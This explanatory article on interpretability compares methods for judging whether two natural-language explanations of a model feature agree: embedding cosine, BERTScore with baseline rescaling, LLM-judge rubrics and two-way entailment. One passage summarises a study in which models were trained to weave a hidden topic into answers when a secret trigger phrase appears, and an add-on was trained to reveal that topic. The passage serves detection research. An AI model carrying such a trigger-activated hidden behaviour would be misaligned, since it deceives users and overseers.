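# Deciding when two natural-language explanations of a model component mean the same thing

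## What is being compared, and what could "the same meaning" be?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in short phrases, what the internal parts of another model respond to. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) prints a random sample of these phrases, including "descriptions of visual attention or focus" and "references to specific tech products and their features". Researchers have produced millions of them, and one part of a model often has several, because two runs of the same software, or two research groups, seldom produce the same wording. To claim that the descriptions are stable, or that two teams have made the same finding, researchers must therefore decide whether differently worded phrases have the same meaning.

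### Neurons, features and activating examples

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. A neuron is a single unit in that computation, and its activation is the number it produces at a given token. To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher collects texts where its activation is high, called its activating examples, and looks for what they have in common.

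Often they have nothing in common. Many neurons are active in several unrelated contexts, and no short phrase covers them all. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of simpler parts. If x is the vector of activations at some token, the autoencoder approximates it as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

where each d is a fixed direction, each f(x) is a number that is zero or positive, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the gap between x and x̂ and the total size of the f values, so that almost all of them are zero at any one token. Each numbered unit in the sum is a feature, with f(x) as its activation, and the full set of F features is a dictionary.

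In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest has about 34 million features, but in all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. One feature is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team also checked whether features merely duplicated neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. A "component" is any part of a model that someone can describe on its own, such as a neuron or a feature.

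### From examples to a sentence

The standard routine for generating and scoring explanations comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied it to GPT-2 XL, a small model even then. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and kept, for each neuron, the 20 that activated it most. GPT-4, the explainer, received those texts with their activations and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 also served as the scorer, using only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a test text. The neuron's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. OpenAI's summary of the project, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons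 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a similar routine for sparse autoencoders. They give the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. A worked example in the prompt has three excerpts with the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and gives the answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The shorter answer "common idioms" would also be true of all three excerpts. The excerpts don't settle which of the two descriptions to choose, and many of the disagreements between explanations come from choices like this.

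The explainer doesn't have to be a powerful model. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up a set of features on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects explanations, and found that the small model gemini-2.5-flash-lite had written the explanation for every feature in the set.

### Why two explanations end up side by side

The simplest case for comparing explanations is a repeated run of the same routine. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists the prompt, the fine-tuning strategy and the dataset among the factors that affect how well the routine works, so a researcher who changes any of them has reason to check whether the explanations changed too. Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of examples also matters, since an explainer tends to write a narrower description when it is given only the strongest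 activations than when it is given a sample of all of them.

A second reason to compare descriptions is to see whether one explainer's can replace another's. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wanted to use Neuronpedia's descriptions in place of their own. They regenerated descriptions for 1,080 features and reported that the two sets match. Their evidence was that 46% of Neuronpedia's descriptions and 48% of their own passed a test of whether texts written to fit a description activate the feature. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally accurate on average, but hardly any evidence that the two descriptions of a given feature agree, since two sets could pass equally often while describing every feature differently.

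Researchers also compare explanations to grade an explainer they have trained. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) taught a model to write an explanation from a feature's direction d, without activating examples. A language model then judged whether each explanation agreed with Neuronpedia's. In the best configuration, it found agreement for 52.3% of 1,000 test features. Whether that is a good result depends on what the judge counted as agreement. Meng and colleagues add that agreement with a reference label does not establish that an explanation is correct.

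Finally, the two explanations may describe features from separate dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-feature dictionary has a Golden Gate Bridge feature. Their dictionary of about one million features has a feature for popular tourist attractions, which is active on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. Someone comparing the two features by their descriptions has to decide whether the second is the same as the first, a broader but related feature, or something else.

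### Four things "the same" can mean

The crudest sense of "the same meaning" is similar wording. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used it to test whether an explainer needs to know which layer of the model a feature comes from. When the layer number was removed from the question, 77.3% of the tokens in the new explanations matched the originals, and when the layer number was wrong, 75.2% did. The paper calls these figures conservative because a rewording with the same meaning counts as a mismatch. Two explanations can also share most of their words but have opposite meanings, as with "nouns that end in s" and "nouns that do not end in s".

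Two explanations can mean the same thing without sharing any words, as "palindromes" and "words that read the same in both directions" do. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) distinguishes lexical equivalence (the same symbols) from semantic equivalence (the same meaning). The usual test for semantic equivalence is implication in both directions. For instance, *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) puts two answers to a question in one class if and only if each entails the other in the context of that question. Explanations are usually phrases, not sentences, so the test becomes whether "this token fits description A" implies "this token fits description B", and the reverse.

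Requiring two sentences to imply each other is stricter than everyday judgement. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) examined sentence pairs that annotators had labelled for both paraphrase and implication. Of the pairs they considered paraphrases, 64% implied each other, 28% had implication in only one direction, and 8% had none. Software that applies the two-way test can be looser than the definition. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports that its version sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent. As a result, A can match B and B can match C while A does not match C, which makes it harder to sort explanations into groups.

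The third sense of meaning is extension, the set of texts or tokens to which an explanation applies. This is close to what an explanation is for. *SAGE* (2025) defines the explainer's task as describing the input patterns that cause a feature to activate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the idea by treating the meaning of an explanation E as a set of strings, ⟦E⟧. On a test set Q, E is right about a neuron if, for every string q in Q, the neuron's activation is above zero exactly when q belongs to ⟦E⟧.

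Two explanations with the same meaning have the same extension on every text, but having the same extension on one test set doesn't show that they mean the same thing. For example, "the year 2000" and "the years 2000 and 2001" differ in meaning but pick out the same tokens in any text that never mentions 2001.

The last thing to compare is the effect on the model's output. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. Two such neurons would have the same extension and could share the explanation "periods" but have different effects. Conversely, a feature active in football reports and another active in election coverage could both make the word "victory" more likely.

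Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a real feature that activates on texts about competition in business but, when amplified, turns the model's output to war. "Business competition" and "war" are both fair descriptions of it, though neither implies the other. Together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which is probably the best description of the feature. Someone who compares a description of a feature's inputs with a description of its effects can therefore find a disagreement even when both are right.

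### Three descriptions of one feature

Suppose three runs describe the same feature as "plural nouns", "nouns ending in s" and "words for groups of animals". This is a made-up example of an ordinary situation. An explainer whose examples happened to include "herds", "flocks" and "packs" could have written any of the three.

Taken as extensions, two descriptions can stand in four relations. They are equivalent if they cover exactly the same items. One is narrower if the other covers everything it covers and more besides. They are overlapping if they have some items in common and each also has items of its own, and disjoint if they have none in common. If "words for groups of animals" means collective nouns such as "herd", in the singular or the plural, the three pairs come out like this for English at large:

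| Pair | Covered by both | Only by the first | Only by the second | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" / "nouns ending in s" | dogs | children | bus | overlapping |
| "plural nouns" / "words for groups of animals" | herds | tables | herd | overlapping |
| "nouns ending in s" / "words for groups of animals" | flocks | glass | flock | overlapping |

How these explanations relate depends on the text. In a text with no word like "bus" or "glass", every noun ending in s is a plural, so "nouns ending in s" is narrower than "plural nouns". If the text also has no plurals like "children" and "mice", the two are equivalent. If the only group words in a text are "a herd" and "a flock", "words for groups of animals" is disjoint from the other two.

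The phrases are also ambiguous. Some readers would count "wolves" as a word for a group of animals. If the phrase means only the plural names of animals, it is narrower than "plural nouns" in any text. Huang and colleagues found this vagueness throughout the explanations from the OpenAI project, more than 30% of which contain "related to". One explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether a question mark counts. Such an explanation has no definite relation to another until someone chooses a reading.

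A single similarity number can't show which of two descriptions is broader, because the similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A. For example, we can compare "plural nouns" with "nouns ending in s" in three imaginary texts by dividing the number of nouns that both descriptions cover by the number that at least one covers.

| Text | Plural nouns | Nouns ending in s | Both | Similarity | Relation |
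|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 80 | 80 | 0.8 | "nouns ending in s" is narrower |
| Second | 80 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 | "plural nouns" is narrower |
| Third | 90 | 90 | 80 | 0.8 | overlapping |

The similarity is 0.8 for every text. Measuring both the share of plural nouns that end in s and the share of nouns ending in s that are plural would distinguish the texts. These shares are 80% and 100% in the first text, and 100% and 80% in the second.

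It matters in practice which of two descriptions is broader, because either the narrower or the broader one may be better. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia describes as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that description did not activate the feature, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the broader description did better. The narrower description covered only buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, while the broader one also included "buff" and "Buffy". The scorer sorted active from inactive texts with 93% accuracy using the broader description and 74% using the narrower one.

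### Four families of method

Embedding similarity measures how close two explanations are in wording and topic. It is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a text encoder assigns to them. Language-model judges and human raters read both explanations and try to rate how close they are in meaning. Prediction tests give each explanation to a scorer and compare the resulting predictions on the same set of texts. This measures sameness of extension on those texts. If the researcher instead amplifies the component and examines what the model then writes, the test measures sameness of effect.

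## What does a high embedding similarity between two explanations show?

A high embedding similarity shows that two explanations have similar wording and topics, but they may still apply to different texts. Whether a score counts as high also depends on the encoder. Some popular text encoders rarely give any two English phrases a similarity below 0.7, so two unrelated explanations may score 0.8.

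### From two phrases to one number

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared explanations of sparse-autoencoder features with an encoder called E5-small-v2, and their calculation is typical. The software splits an explanation into n tokens, and the encoder computes a vector h for each one. These vectors depend on context, so "bank" gets one vector in "river bank" and another in "bank loans". The software then averages them, a step called mean pooling:

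v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The other explanation gets a vector u in the same way. The cosine is then

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two copies of the same text always have a cosine of 1.

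No step of this calculation tests whether one description implies the other. Averaging also dilutes each word, even one that changes the meaning of the whole explanation. Each word supplies about a tenth of the pooled vector in a ten-word explanation and about a fortieth in a forty-word one. A word's total influence is larger than this share, because it also affects the vectors of its neighbours.

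### BERTScore: matching token by token

BERTScore compares the tokens' vectors directly instead of averaging them. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed it to grade machine translations and image captions against human-written references. Older measures counted shared words, which led to obvious mistakes. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", two of them scored "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

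Call one explanation the reference, with token vectors r₁ to r_k, and the other the candidate, with token vectors c₁ to c_m. All the vectors are scaled to length 1, so that r · c is a cosine. Each token is then matched with the most similar token on the other side:

Recall: R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ (rᵢ · cⱼ)

Precision: P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ (rᵢ · cⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall is the average match quality over the reference's tokens, and precision is the average over the candidate's tokens. The matching is greedy, so each token is paired with its best match in the other text, even if another token is already paired with that match.

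Suppose the reference is "plural nouns", the candidate is "nouns ending in s", and the token cosines are those below, which are made up but in a realistic range.

| | nouns | ending | in | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **plural** | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| **nouns** | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The best match for "plural" scores 0.88 and the best for "nouns" scores 0.97, so recall, their average, is 0.925. The best matches for the four candidate words score 0.97, 0.85, 0.83 and 0.88, so precision, their average, is 0.883. The resulting F1 of 0.90 makes the two explanations look nearly identical, although only one word has a real counterpart.

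### Why the raw number isn't on a scale from 0 to 1

The E5 team acknowledges the problem on the page for its *E5-large* encoder on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The team writes that the encoder's cosine similarities lie around 0.7 to 1.0, and that their order matters, not their absolute values. The page for *e5 small v2*, the encoder that van der Ben and colleagues used, has the same notice.

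The team traces the narrow range to a training setting. During training, the encoder receives a text, one matching text and many that don't match. If s is the cosine with the matching text and the sum runs over all the texts on offer, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log( e^(s/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ) )

where the constant τ, called the temperature, is 0.01 for E5. Adding the same amount to every cosine leaves this loss unchanged, so training controls the gaps between cosines and not their level. At such a low temperature, small gaps are enough. A matching text at 0.90 outweighs a non-matching one at 0.80 by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. There is little to gain by pushing unrelated texts down to 0.

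Geometrically, a high floor means that all the vectors share a large component. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) differ only in their second coordinates, which have opposite signs, but their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. More generally, for vectors of length 1, the average cosine of randomly drawn pairs equals the squared length of the average vector. Much of a cosine of 0.8 between two explanations can therefore come from what all English phrases have in common.

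Unrelated texts score higher with some encoders than with others. In Hugging Face's *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH* discussion, a user complained that unrelated sentences scored 0.79, and someone replied that the scores are meant to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones. In Hugging Face's *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity* discussion, a user got 0.31 for "cat" and "mouse" and 0.04 for "cat" and "clock" from a multilingual MiniLM encoder. This was a casual test on single words, but it shows why a threshold such as "above 0.7 counts as a match" can't be reused with a different encoder.

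BERTScore also has a floor. It is about 0.83 with RoBERTa-large, the default encoder for English and the one van der Ben and colleagues used. This figure follows from an example on the *BERTScore* page of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where the same texts have an F1 of 0.959 before correction for the floor and 0.759 after it.

### Rescaling by the unrelated-pair baseline

To make such numbers readable, Zhang and colleagues measured what unrelated texts get. For each language and encoder, they made a million pairs by putting two random web sentences together, and averaged the BERTScores. Call this average b, the unrelated-pair baseline. A raw score x then becomes

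rescaled score = (x − b) / (1 − b)

A pair that does no better than the average random pair gets 0, and a perfect match gets 1. Putting the two F1 values from the software's example into the formula and solving for b gives 0.831. With that baseline, raw scores convert like this:

| Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | about 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

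In the made-up example, rescaling lowers the score for "plural nouns" and "nouns ending in s" from 0.903 to 0.43. A pair that scores below the baseline gets a negative number. Zhang and colleagues point out that rescaling never changes the order of the scores and only makes them easier to read. A score of 0.43 means the pair is 43% of the way from the average random pair to a perfect match, not that the two explanations share 43% of their meaning.

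The baseline is an average, so many unrelated pairs score above it. In the Hugging Face thread *Why this BERTScore has a high precision?*, two unrelated sentences had a raw precision of 0.86 with RoBERTa-large, or about 0.18 after rescaling. Setting a threshold therefore requires knowing the spread of scores for unrelated pairs as well as their average.

Random web sentences are also the wrong baseline for explanations. They vary in subject, style and length, whereas explanations of features are mostly short noun phrases on linguistic or technical subjects, and many share expressions such as "references to" and "related to". Two explanations of unrelated features are therefore likely to score higher than two unrelated web sentences. The natural remedy is to calculate b from explanations of randomly paired, different components, using the same explainer, prompt and encoder as in the comparison.

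The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose two runs of a pipeline give explanations with an average F1 of 0.93. With the web baseline of 0.83, the rescaled score is 0.59, which suggests substantial agreement between the runs. If randomly paired explanations average 0.90 and that average is used as the baseline instead, the score falls to 0.30, which suggests that most of the apparent agreement is common to all explanations.

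### When embeddings and a judge disagree

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) directly compared embedding scores with a language-model judge's ratings in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They trained models to work a hidden topic into their answers whenever a secret trigger phrase came up, then trained an add-on that makes such a model name its topic. The texts compared in each test are the model's guess and the true topic, both usually a few words long, rather than feature labels. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated their similarity from 1 to 5.

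To check that their results didn't depend on the judge, Goel and colleagues scored the guesses again using the cosine similarity of embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They rescaled the similarities so that the lowest in the whole sample became 1 and the highest became 5. With both scoring methods, their add-on beat the baselines for all five models.

That agreement is real but was easy to achieve. On one of the models, Qwen3-4B, the judge gave 87% of the add-on's guesses a 5, while simply asking the model for its topic produced guesses that got a 1 in 85% of cases. Almost any measure can tell a set of near-perfect answers from a set of mostly unrelated ones. Two explanations of the same feature usually fall somewhere in between, and there the individual pairs are more informative. Goel and colleagues list those where the two methods differed most:

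| Guess | True topic | Judge | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Oracle of Delphi | 5 | 2.73 |
| science | Unfalsifiable Claim | 4 | 1.72 |
| Internet memes | Expanding Brain | 4 | 1.69 |
| statistics | Confusion of Correlation and Causation | 4 | 1.63 |
| Halo | Halo Effect in Marketing | 1 | 3.54 |
| Expanding Brain Cells | Expanding Brain | 2 | 4.48 |
| Mass gatherings | Mass | 1 | 3.03 |
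| Machine Learning | Learning Agility | 1 | 2.58 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that the embedding score rewards lexical overlap (shared words), while the judge is better at recognising conceptual equivalence (the same idea in other words). The lower half of the table supports the first conclusion well. "Halo" on its own suggests a ring of light or a video game, not the halo effect in marketing, where a good opinion of one product spreads to others from the same brand. Yet "Halo" gets a higher embedding score than "Pythia", the title of the priestess who spoke as the Oracle of Delphi.

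The evidence for the second part is weaker. "Pythia" is a clear case, but in the next three rows the guess is much broader than the truth. "Expanding Brain" is one of thousands of internet memes, and confusing correlation with causation is one mistake in statistics. Whether "statistics" deserves a 4 depends on how much credit the judge's instructions should give for naming the right general area. Someone checking whether two explanations pick out the same texts could reasonably prefer the embedding score to the judge's in all three rows.

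These eight pairs are the extremes, so they don't show how often the two methods disagree. The topics are also shorter than most explanations. "Mass" alone doesn't give an encoder the context to identify which sense is meant, as "the word 'mass' in physics problems" or "Catholic mass and other church services" would. Confusions like the one over "Halo" are probably rarer with full explanations, but they could still occur with feature labels, which can be as short as "periods" or "common idioms".

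### Negation, stock phrases, length and specificity

The formulas for BERTScore show why negation is a problem. Take "nouns that end in s" as the reference and "nouns that do not end in s" as the candidate, which repeats every word of the reference and adds only "do" and "not". Suppose, again with made-up values, that the repeated words match at 0.97 and the two extra words at 0.85. Recall is then 0.97, precision is 0.94 and F1 is 0.95, or 0.72 after rescaling. These two descriptions never apply to the same noun, yet they score far above the pair "plural nouns" and "nouns ending in s", which overlap heavily. A good encoder may shift the vectors of "end" and "s" when "not" comes before them, but unless the vectors of the repeated words shift, two extra words out of seven can't lower the average much.

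Zhang and colleagues tested a related weakness using PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning because the word order differs. BERTScore performed better on these pairs than the older measures did. This is a modest standard, since several of those measures count shared words or short sequences of words.

Stock phrases raise the similarity of every pair that contains them. One remedy is to forbid them, and van der Ben and colleagues did so in part: their prompt tells the explainer not to start with "This feature activates for/when/on" or similar phrases. Another is to give common words less weight. BERTScore has an option for this, which weights each token w by its inverse document frequency:

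idf(w) = −log(share of reference texts that contain w)

Recall then becomes a weighted average, and precision can be weighted in the same way. Over 30% of the OpenAI project's explanations contain "related to". If those explanations are the reference texts, "related" has a weight of at most 1.2 (using natural logarithms), while a word that occurs in one explanation in a thousand has a weight of 6.9. This may also help with negation, because "not" is common in ordinary prose but probably rare in explanations, so it would get a large weight. However, the BERTScore team warns on its PyPI page that the weights become inaccurate when the set of reference texts is too small.

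Length affects precision and recall differently. If the reference is "plural nouns" and the candidate is "plural nouns in French", recall is high and precision is lower, because the added words have no good match. But this difference doesn't show which description is narrower. The matching treats words that add a condition the same as words that add an alternative, so "plural nouns and verbs" produces the same pattern even though it is broader than "plural nouns". F1 is symmetric, because swapping the reference and the candidate only swaps precision and recall, so it doesn't even show which description is longer.

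Embedding similarity can be high even when two texts conflict on details, because texts on the same subject resemble each other. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 language models what they knew about 4,685 people, tools and other entities, and compared each answer with a reference text. Fluent inventions scored well on embedding similarity, so Li and Shi used it only as a diagnostic and left the verdict to a judge. An invented biography of a mathematician has the same vocabulary and structure as a true one but the wrong facts. Similarly, the explanations "opening brackets in Python code" and "closing brackets in Python code" differ by only one word, but no token fits both.

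All four problems make explanations that disagree look alike. The "Pythia" pair shows the opposite error, where explanations that agree look different. A high similarity is therefore weak evidence that two explanations apply to the same texts, and a low one is only moderate evidence that they don't. Adding a second embedding measure helps little. van der Ben and colleagues found that cosine similarity and BERTScore were highly consistent with each other, and that both stayed high even where the explanations' scores varied substantially.

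### What embeddings are good for

Embeddings are still useful because comparing them takes little compute. Suppose a researcher wants to find similar explanations across two dictionaries, each with a million explained features. There are a trillion pairs, so a judge that rated a thousand per second would need about 32 years. An encoder only has to run two million times, once for each explanation, and each comparison is then a single dot product. A modern graphics processor can compute all trillion in minutes with vectors of 1,024 numbers, the size E5-large produces. This advantage applies mainly to methods that pool each explanation into one vector. BERTScore compares every token in one explanation with every token in the other, so two 15-token explanations need 225 dot products instead of one.

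Embedding scores are also repeatable if the encoder and its settings stay the same, apart from differences between software versions that the E5 team calls negligible. The BERTScore package supports about 130 encoders, and its developers ask users to publish a code that records the encoder, layer, weighting and software version. They now recommend an encoder whose scores correlate better with human ratings than RoBERTa-large's do.

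These strengths make embeddings most useful for finding candidates. In the Hugging Face discussion *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, the account that publishes E5 told a user who was struggling to set a threshold that the ranking of the scores is still informative. The account added that search systems commonly use embeddings to fetch the best few documents, then a slower, more powerful model to rank them. For the two dictionaries, this would mean keeping the 20 nearest explanations for each feature in the first one. That leaves 20 million pairs, which the imaginary judge could rate in under six hours.

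The shortlist can leave out true matches, because the judge compares only the pairs that the encoder ranks highest. If one explanation is "Pythia" and its true counterpart is "Oracle of Delphi", twenty explanations about other Greek priestesses, or about software called Pythia, could rank above the counterpart and fill the list. A list of 200 would miss fewer such pairs, but the judging would take more than two days. And with a million explanations to choose from, the best match may have a high similarity even if none of them describes the same feature.

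## Can a language model judge whether two explanations match?

A language model that reads both explanations can recognise that "Pythia" and "Oracle of Delphi" belong together, even though an encoder gave the pair only a middling score. But its judgment depends heavily on how the prompt defines a match. The language model usually reads only the two explanations, so it can't check whether either is true of the component.

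### Three designs

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses a graded rubric from 1 ("completely unrelated to expected") to 5 ("same as expected, or highly similar"), with a worked example for each rating. A pair of descriptions, one about cooking recipes and the other about financial transactions, gets a 1. "Mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 when the expected description is "references to music". "Mentions of Shakespeare's plays" gets a 5 when the expected description is "references to works by Shakespeare", although Shakespeare also wrote sonnets. A description narrower than the expected one can therefore get either a 4 or a 5.

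A yes-or-no question is simpler, but it can be strict or lenient. Meng and colleagues wrote a lenient prompt. The judge must answer yes if the two concepts are synonymous, overlap strongly, have a strong logical or contextual association, or if one includes the other. It should answer no only when they are "meaningfully unrelated". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues graded answers with a much stricter question. They asked GPT-4 whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one in the context of the question.

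The two-way entailment test comes from work on semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the meaning of its answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced it. The method samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different and 0.33 if the first two share a group, so the result depends on the grouping.

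A small classifier forms the groups by comparing answers in pairs. It labels the relation of the first answer to the second as entailment, neutral or contradiction, then labels the relation in the other direction. The two answers share a group only if both labels are entailment. In a check against 300 hand-labelled answers, the classifier was right on 92.7% of answers to one set of questions and 95.5% of answers to another.

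The classifier read each answer together with its question. "Paris" alone implies nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris." Phrasing two explanations as statements about the same token gives them a similar context.

### How the designs treat a narrower description

The table shows the verdicts that result from applying these instructions literally to the running example. It includes both readings of "words for groups of animals", which could mean plural animal names such as "wolves" or collective nouns such as "herd". A real judge could disagree with any of these verdicts.

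| Compared with "plural nouns" | Relation | Five-point rubric | Lenient yes-or-no | Strict yes-or-no | Two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plural names of animals" | narrower | 4 or 5 | yes | no | fails in one direction |
| "nouns ending in s" | overlapping | 3 or 4 | yes | no | fails in both |
| "collective nouns for animals" | overlapping | 2 or 3 | unclear | no | fails in both |

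The narrower description counts as a near-perfect match, a match or a mismatch, depending on the design. If most disagreements between two runs were of this kind, measured stability could range from almost none with the strict question to almost complete with the lenient one.

Only the entailment test shows which description is narrower. "This token is a plural animal name" implies "this token is a plural noun", but not the reverse. Researchers can distinguish all four relations between extensions if they keep the answers for the two directions separate, but not if they combine them into a single verdict. If each description implies the other, they are equivalent. If only one implies the other, that one is narrower. If neither implies the other, they are disjoint if they contradict each other and probably overlap if they don't.

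Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem with dates. A model that was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The test put these answers in different groups, so the model looked uncertain when it was only varying the level of detail. Farquhar and colleagues considered the difference probably irrelevant in that context. A difference in detail is often relevant for explanations, because "plural nouns" applies to many tokens that "plural names of animals" doesn't.

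The experiments on biographies used a looser rule, which accepts a pair if at least one text entails the other and there is no contradiction between them. This rule would accept "plural nouns" and "plural names of animals" but still reject "plural nouns" and "nouns ending in s".

*VISTA* (2026) keeps the two-way test but loosens its prompt. The judge should ignore differences in "wording or detail level" and ask whether the core claim of one response covers that of the other, so a narrower description might pass in both directions. *VISTA* also groups two responses if a chain of matches connects them. Applied to explanations, this could group descriptions with different meanings. If "plural names of animals" and "plural names of tools" both match "plural nouns", all three end up together, even though hardly any token fits both of the narrower descriptions.

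### The judge in the self-explanation study

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests whether a model can learn to explain its own internal workings better than another model can. The researchers trained several explainers to produce the Neuronpedia label for a Llama-3.1-8B feature from the feature's direction alone, then tested them on 1,550 features left out of the training.

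The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each new explanation with the Neuronpedia label and rated the match from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled these ratings linearly to scores from 0 to 1. They also calculated a simulation score, which doesn't use the Neuronpedia label. It is the same kind of correlation between predicted and true activations that OpenAI used for neurons. The table gives the average of each score, multiplied by 100.

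| Explainer | Judge | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, small add-on trained | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 74.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
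| The Neuronpedia labels themselves | 100 | 43.3 |

The 70B model represents text with longer vectors than the 8B model, so it needs an extra layer to convert the feature directions. In the "aligned" version, the researchers trained this layer in advance to match the two models' activations.

On both measures, every trained explainer beats the two baselines, and the 8B Llama models beat Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer. Llama-3.1-8B also learns quickly, reaching 71% of its final judge score and 80% of its final simulation score with 0.8% of the training features. In another experiment, which needed no judge, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict what Qwen3-8B would output after a change to its internal activations. Qwen3-8B was exactly right in 64.0% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 54.1%.

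The two measures rank the explainers differently. The rank correlation is 0.67 across all nine explainers but −0.9 among the judge's top five, an almost complete reversal. Some of this disagreement is noise, since the top four judge scores are statistically indistinguishable. Two differences are better supported. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the highest judge score but a simulation score significantly below the best. The aligned 70B model has a significantly lower judge score than the best explainer, but its simulation score is level with the best.

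This affects the study's main claim. Llama-3.1-8B explains its own features slightly better than the aligned 70B model does by the judge's scores, but the two are equal by the simulation scores. The stronger evidence comes from a test on whole activation vectors instead of single features. Whole vectors have no reference labels, so the researchers used only the simulation score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 and the aligned 70B model scored 33.8.

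The prompt also includes the rule "If unsure between 4 and 5, choose 5." Changing a 4 to a 5 raises a pair's score from 0.75 to 1. If this happened for one pair in five, the average would rise by 5 points, nearly the gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The rule applies to every explainer, so it may not change their order, but it makes a score of 76 hard to interpret as a level of agreement. An average near 76 could mean that nearly every explanation was a close match, or that three quarters were perfect matches and the rest were unrelated.

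### What the judge cannot see

The judge is prompted to assess whether the description accurately describes "when this feature activates". But it receives only the predicted description and the expected one (the label), not the activations, so it can only assess whether the two descriptions are similar. If the label is wrong, an explainer scores higher for reproducing the mistake than for correcting it.

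The researchers inspected 100 explanations that had received a score of 0. They attributed 43.5% of these scores to noisy or incorrect Neuronpedia labels and 11% to errors by the judge. In 18% of cases the feature was active so rarely that it was hard to describe, and only about 27% were ordinary mistakes by the explainer. One incorrect Neuronpedia label describes a feature as technical terms about computational processes, when the feature is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The trained explainer received a score of 0 for correctly describing it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts.

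An audit of zeros finds cases where a bad label lowered the explainer's score, but misses those where the explainer learned to write the same kind of bad label and the judge gave it points. The bottom row of the table suggests that label quality matters overall. Neuronpedia's labels score 100 with the judge because they are compared with themselves, but four of the explainers trained on such labels have higher simulation scores than the labels do.

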